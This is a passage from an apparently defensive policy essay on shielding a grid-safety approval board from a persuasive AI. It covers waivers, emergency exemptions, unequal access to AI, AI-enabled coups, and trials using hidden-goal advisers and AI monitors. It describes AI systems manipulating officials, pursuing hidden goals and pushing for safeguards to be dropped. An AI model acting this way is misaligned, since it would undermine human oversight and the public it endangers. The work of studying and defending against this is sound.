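
All these rules share a weakness, because people make, waive and enforce them, and a persuader can target those people too. If the developer can convince one official that the old controls are about to fail and there is no time for the checks, it doesn't have to convince three members that its system is safe.

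Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the engineers stop half of all serious flaws, the advocate stops 60% of those they miss, and the wait and second vote stop 30% of the rest. A flaw gets past all three with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 14%. If there is also a 20% chance that the developer wins a waiver that removes all three, the figure rises to

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.14 = 0.312

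or about 31%. A new safeguard that halved the 14% would bring the total down only to 26%, whereas halving the chance of a waiver would bring it down to 23%.

A persuader gains more from changing the rules than from winning a single exemption, because the change affects every later application. Rule changes may also be easier to pursue, since the strict US ban on *ex parte* contact covers formal cases but not informal rulemaking, and legislators may talk to almost anyone. The developer's system could therefore spend months advising the people who write the board's rules, even while those rules forbid it to talk to the board. It could argue for changes using true statements about blackouts that happened while regulators were still checking paperwork.

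Even genuine emergencies weaken safeguards. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, warns that wars, pandemics and natural disasters could lead governments to deploy AI systems quickly under emergency powers, with little oversight.

An institution can also abandon a safeguard without deciding to. Specialists checked every asylum summary in the Home Office pilot, but later checked only 0.3%. Staff may also not know the rules. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of several countries, found that frontline workers used generative AI at least as much as other public employees but knew less about the rules for it. It recommends attaching guidance to the tools. The board could go further and have its software block the final vote until the file contains every required test result.

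### Making waivers harder to get

One remedy is to let only a separate body grant waivers. If the developer has a 20% chance of persuading the board to ask for a waiver and a 20% chance of persuading the second body to grant it, and the two decisions are independent, its chance of getting the waiver is 4%. The decisions won't be fully independent if both bodies read the same memo about failing controls, so the second body should hear from the grid's operators and the advocate before it decides.

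A separate body can't stop a legislature from overruling it. In 1978, the US Supreme Court halted the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee because it threatened a small fish, the snail darter. Congress then set up a committee of senior officials that could exempt projects from the law on endangered species. In 1979, the committee unanimously refused to exempt the dam, partly because the benefits did not justify even the cost of finishing it. Later that year, the dam's supporters in Congress attached an exemption to a spending bill, which became law.

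Automatic expiry works only if somebody else has to agree to a renewal. A US national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran for more than four decades. Congress widened a power to collect business records after the September 2001 attacks, but that power lapsed for new investigations in March 2020 when the two houses failed to agree on a renewal. An emergency permit for the grid system might expire after 30 days unless the separate body renewed it based on new test results. The operators would also have to keep the old controls working so they could return to them if the permit expired.

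Publication is the easiest remedy. The board can post each waiver request on the day it arrives, with the requester's name and reasons. Other exemptions may be scattered across orders, memos and procurement decisions that few people read. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests that civil society groups build automated trackers for such documents. Opponents can learn of a request through publication but can't veto it, so publication works best alongside a separate body that has to hear them.

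Another approach is to make the rules harder to change. Forethought notes that US policy on autonomous weapons rests on a directive that the government could rescind at any point, and it wants legislatures to set the rules. In its report on coups, Forethought argues that a leader finds it harder to remove a safeguard when other powerful people would lose by it, and harder to justify removing one that has few drawbacks. This gives the board a reason to keep each step short, since a developer could more easily campaign against a two-year procedure than a 21-week one.

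Rigid rules do damage when they are wrong. Suppose a statute sets the hottest required test at 41 degrees and the region then has a summer of 44. Until the legislature amends the statute, the board may have to approve systems it has good reason to fear. A statute could also err in the other direction by requiring a test that only the old type of control can pass, which would leave the region with avoidable blackouts for years.

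The board could make it easier to add a test than to drop one, for instance by requiring three votes to add a test and four to drop one. But a rival supplier would then find it easy to get more tests added, and after ten years perhaps no system could pass them all. An expiry date on each test would limit this. The board could also delay changes to its rules. Under the Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, a change to the pay of members of Congress can't take effect until after the next election. If changes to the board's rules applied only to later applications, a developer with a case pending would have less reason to seek a change, although a developer willing to wait might still seek one to help its next case.

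I would put in statute only the rules on who may grant a waiver, how long it lasts and what the public must be told. The board should be able to change the list of tests as technology and conditions change.

### Who controls access to AI advice

Limits on contact give power to whoever controls the contact that remains. The two contact engineers decide which questions to ask first, and whoever appoints them can influence what the members learn. The same thing can happen across a whole government if some offices have AI advice and others don't.

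Even fairly weak models give an advantage. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) describes a field experiment in which public employees using generative AI worked 34% faster than a control group and produced work of 17% higher quality. A ministry with such tools could out-argue a parliamentary committee that had banned them for fear of manipulation.

Forethought describes the extreme version, in which only a few people have access to AI that surpasses top human experts in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. If everyone had these abilities, rival groups could keep each other in check. But rising costs, AI that speeds up AI research, and government centralisation could all reduce the number of leading developers. Executives or heads of state might demand unrestricted access to the remaining developers' systems, citing productivity or national security.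 They could use it to seize power, or to find legal weaknesses in the constitution and gradually weaken its limits on their power.

Some unequal access already exists. Forethought reports that an executive order gives parts of the US government privileged access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. That is longer than the grid board's wait, so a ministry seeking approval could have a better model than the advocate throughout the wait. *Mythos and AI enabled coups* makes a similar point about Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for strengthening critical organisations' defences before it releases a model with much better hacking skills. The programme reduces the danger from hacking, but it lets a few private actors decide who can prepare.

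Forethought mainly proposes sharing access. It would make AI skills in strategy and persuasion public wherever possible. Where that is too dangerous, it would give auditors, company employees, legislators from all major parties and trusted foreign officials the same access as the head of state, with several parties monitoring how everyone uses it. It also wants governments to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers, whose models could monitor one another. In the grid case, the ministry, the board and the advocate would get new models on the same day and use different suppliers. Using different suppliers would protect them less if the models make correlated errors.

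People who favour tight gatekeeping reply that each new user is another person for the AI to persuade. They would accept the concentration of power in return for fewer targets, better security and less racing between developers. Forethought concedes that a single centralised project could improve security and reduce racing, but favours avoiding centralisation unless other risks make it necessary.

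Which side is right depends partly on how persuasive the AI is. As with the board's own panel, requiring three of five gatekeepers to agree helps only if the AI would persuade each of them less than half the time. If any one of the five can act alone, sharing the authority is always worse than having a single gatekeeper. An AI that persuades each person 10% of the time would then succeed 41% of the time.

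The two sides also differ in what they fear, with one worried about a person who misuses an obedient AI and the other about an AI that manipulates whoever talks to it. Sharing access to AI is a good defence against the first threat, because rivals with the same tools can see what the person is doing, but a poor defence against the second. A board can respond to both by giving many offices access to AI for criticism and analysis, requiring several people to approve any action, and keeping the applicant's own system away from everyone who votes.

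Tight gatekeeping would also be hard to enforce. AlgorithmWatch cites a study by LRT, Lithuania's public broadcaster, as further evidence that ministers use chatbots to structure their ideas. A minister who loses access at work can open the same chatbot on her own phone, where nobody keeps a log.

### Testing the procedure in advance

The board can try out the procedure on its pool of 40 people, using closed or invented cases so that no real decision is at stake. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) shows what such a trial might look like. In that study, 120 people made four decisions with an AI adviser, such as whom to hire or where to invest. In two of the four, the adviser had a hidden goal, and people made the choice that served this goal 65.4% of the time. When a second, weaker AI read the conversation and sent private warnings, this fell to 30.4%.

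The trial also found that when advisers were honest, the warnings reduced good decisions by 8.6 percentage points, partly because the second AI wrongly flagged a frank discussion of two candidates' strengths as steering. The board needs to make the same comparison for its own procedure, using sound applications as well as flawed ones, or it won't notice if it starts refusing both.

The board would learn more from a failure in such a trial than from a success. If today's AI gets a flawed application past the full procedure, a better model probably can too. If all 40 people refuse the application, the true failure rate could still be as high as 7% (at 95% confidence), and that applies only to the model in the trial. In LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*, the researchers who ran one set of persuasion experiments caution that AI is most persuasive in long conversations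 full of information. Those conditions, they say, may be the hardest to achieve outside the laboratory. This caveat applies less to officials, because reading long technical arguments is part of their job.

The board can learn something about how the safeguards would handle more persuasive AI by repeating the trial with each new generation of models. Suppose wrongful approvals without safeguards rise from 20% to 35% and then to 50%, while under the full procedure they stay near 5%. That would suggest the procedure doesn't rely much on people noticing manipulation, though it could still fail against the next model. The board could also give today's AI unfair advantages, such as the members' private notes and provisional votes, to imitate a system that could guess them.

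Exercises with planted errors test the staff more directly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, research in settings such as aviation shows that people who rely on automated systems overlook problems the system fails to flag and follow its wrong advice. An exercise should therefore include missing results as well as false ones. The report adds that this tendency seems to vary with accountability, so people may behave differently when they know nothing depends on their answer. The board could tell its engineers that some files contain planted errors, without saying which, and reveal the errors before any vote. As with the planted flaws for AI checkers, a good score would be weak evidence that the staff could find flaws hidden by a stronger AI.

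The cheapest test replaces the officials with AI models. The proposal to let only designated staff talk to new models also suggests training a strong model to steer a fixed, weaker one towards chosen outcomes. The gap between the two models is meant to resemble the gap between a superhuman persuader and a person. Its author thinks it 65% likely that the strong model would find inputs that work on the weaker model much as an optical illusion works on the eye. Such inputs might not affect a human.

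Stand-ins can also be too easy to persuade. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, compared leading models with a "persuader" that only repeated that a claim was true or false. This repetition ranked second of six persuaders against an ordinary AI playing a human. In one dialogue it moved the simulated person's belief from 3% to 92%, while GPT-5's arguments hardly moved it. The team then built a stand-in that tracks several related beliefs and updates them by fixed rules, and repetition ranked last against it. An AI judge rated the new stand-in about as human-like as real people, but the stand-in was only slightly better than the others at predicting how particular people's beliefs changed.

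A stand-in that is too rational misleads in the other direction, making a model seem less persuasive than it is. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), Moore, Cooper and colleagues asked persuaders to win support for one of three policies by choosing which facts to reveal. When the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts, and persuaders had to discover what it knew and preferred, OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance, while humans did moderately well. But o3 outperformed the human persuaders when the targets were real people, so a board that had tested it only on the program would have wrongly thought it fairly harmless.

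The *LLM Wardens* experiments support the same conclusion. Hidden-goal advisers succeeded 34.7% of the time with simulated targets, though the simulations covered more kinds of decision than the human trial. Wachowiak and colleagues also simulated the same four decisions and found that single models predicted people's choices badly, while an average over several did somewhat better. The board shouldn't use simulations to estimate how often officials will give in, but it can use them to search for loopholes, because an AI persuader can attack a copy of the rulebook thousands of times in a week. If the persuader keeps winning by asking for a waiver, the board has found a weak rule, even if the simulated officials don't resemble real ones.

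The people who grant waivers need testing as well. Forethought recommends that AI companies appoint a team to try to defeat all their safeguards at once, in conditions as realistic as possible. The board could run a similar drill on a Friday afternoon in January, in which a caller tells the separate body that the old controls are failing and asks it to let the new system take over that night. The body passes if it phones the grid's operators before it answers.
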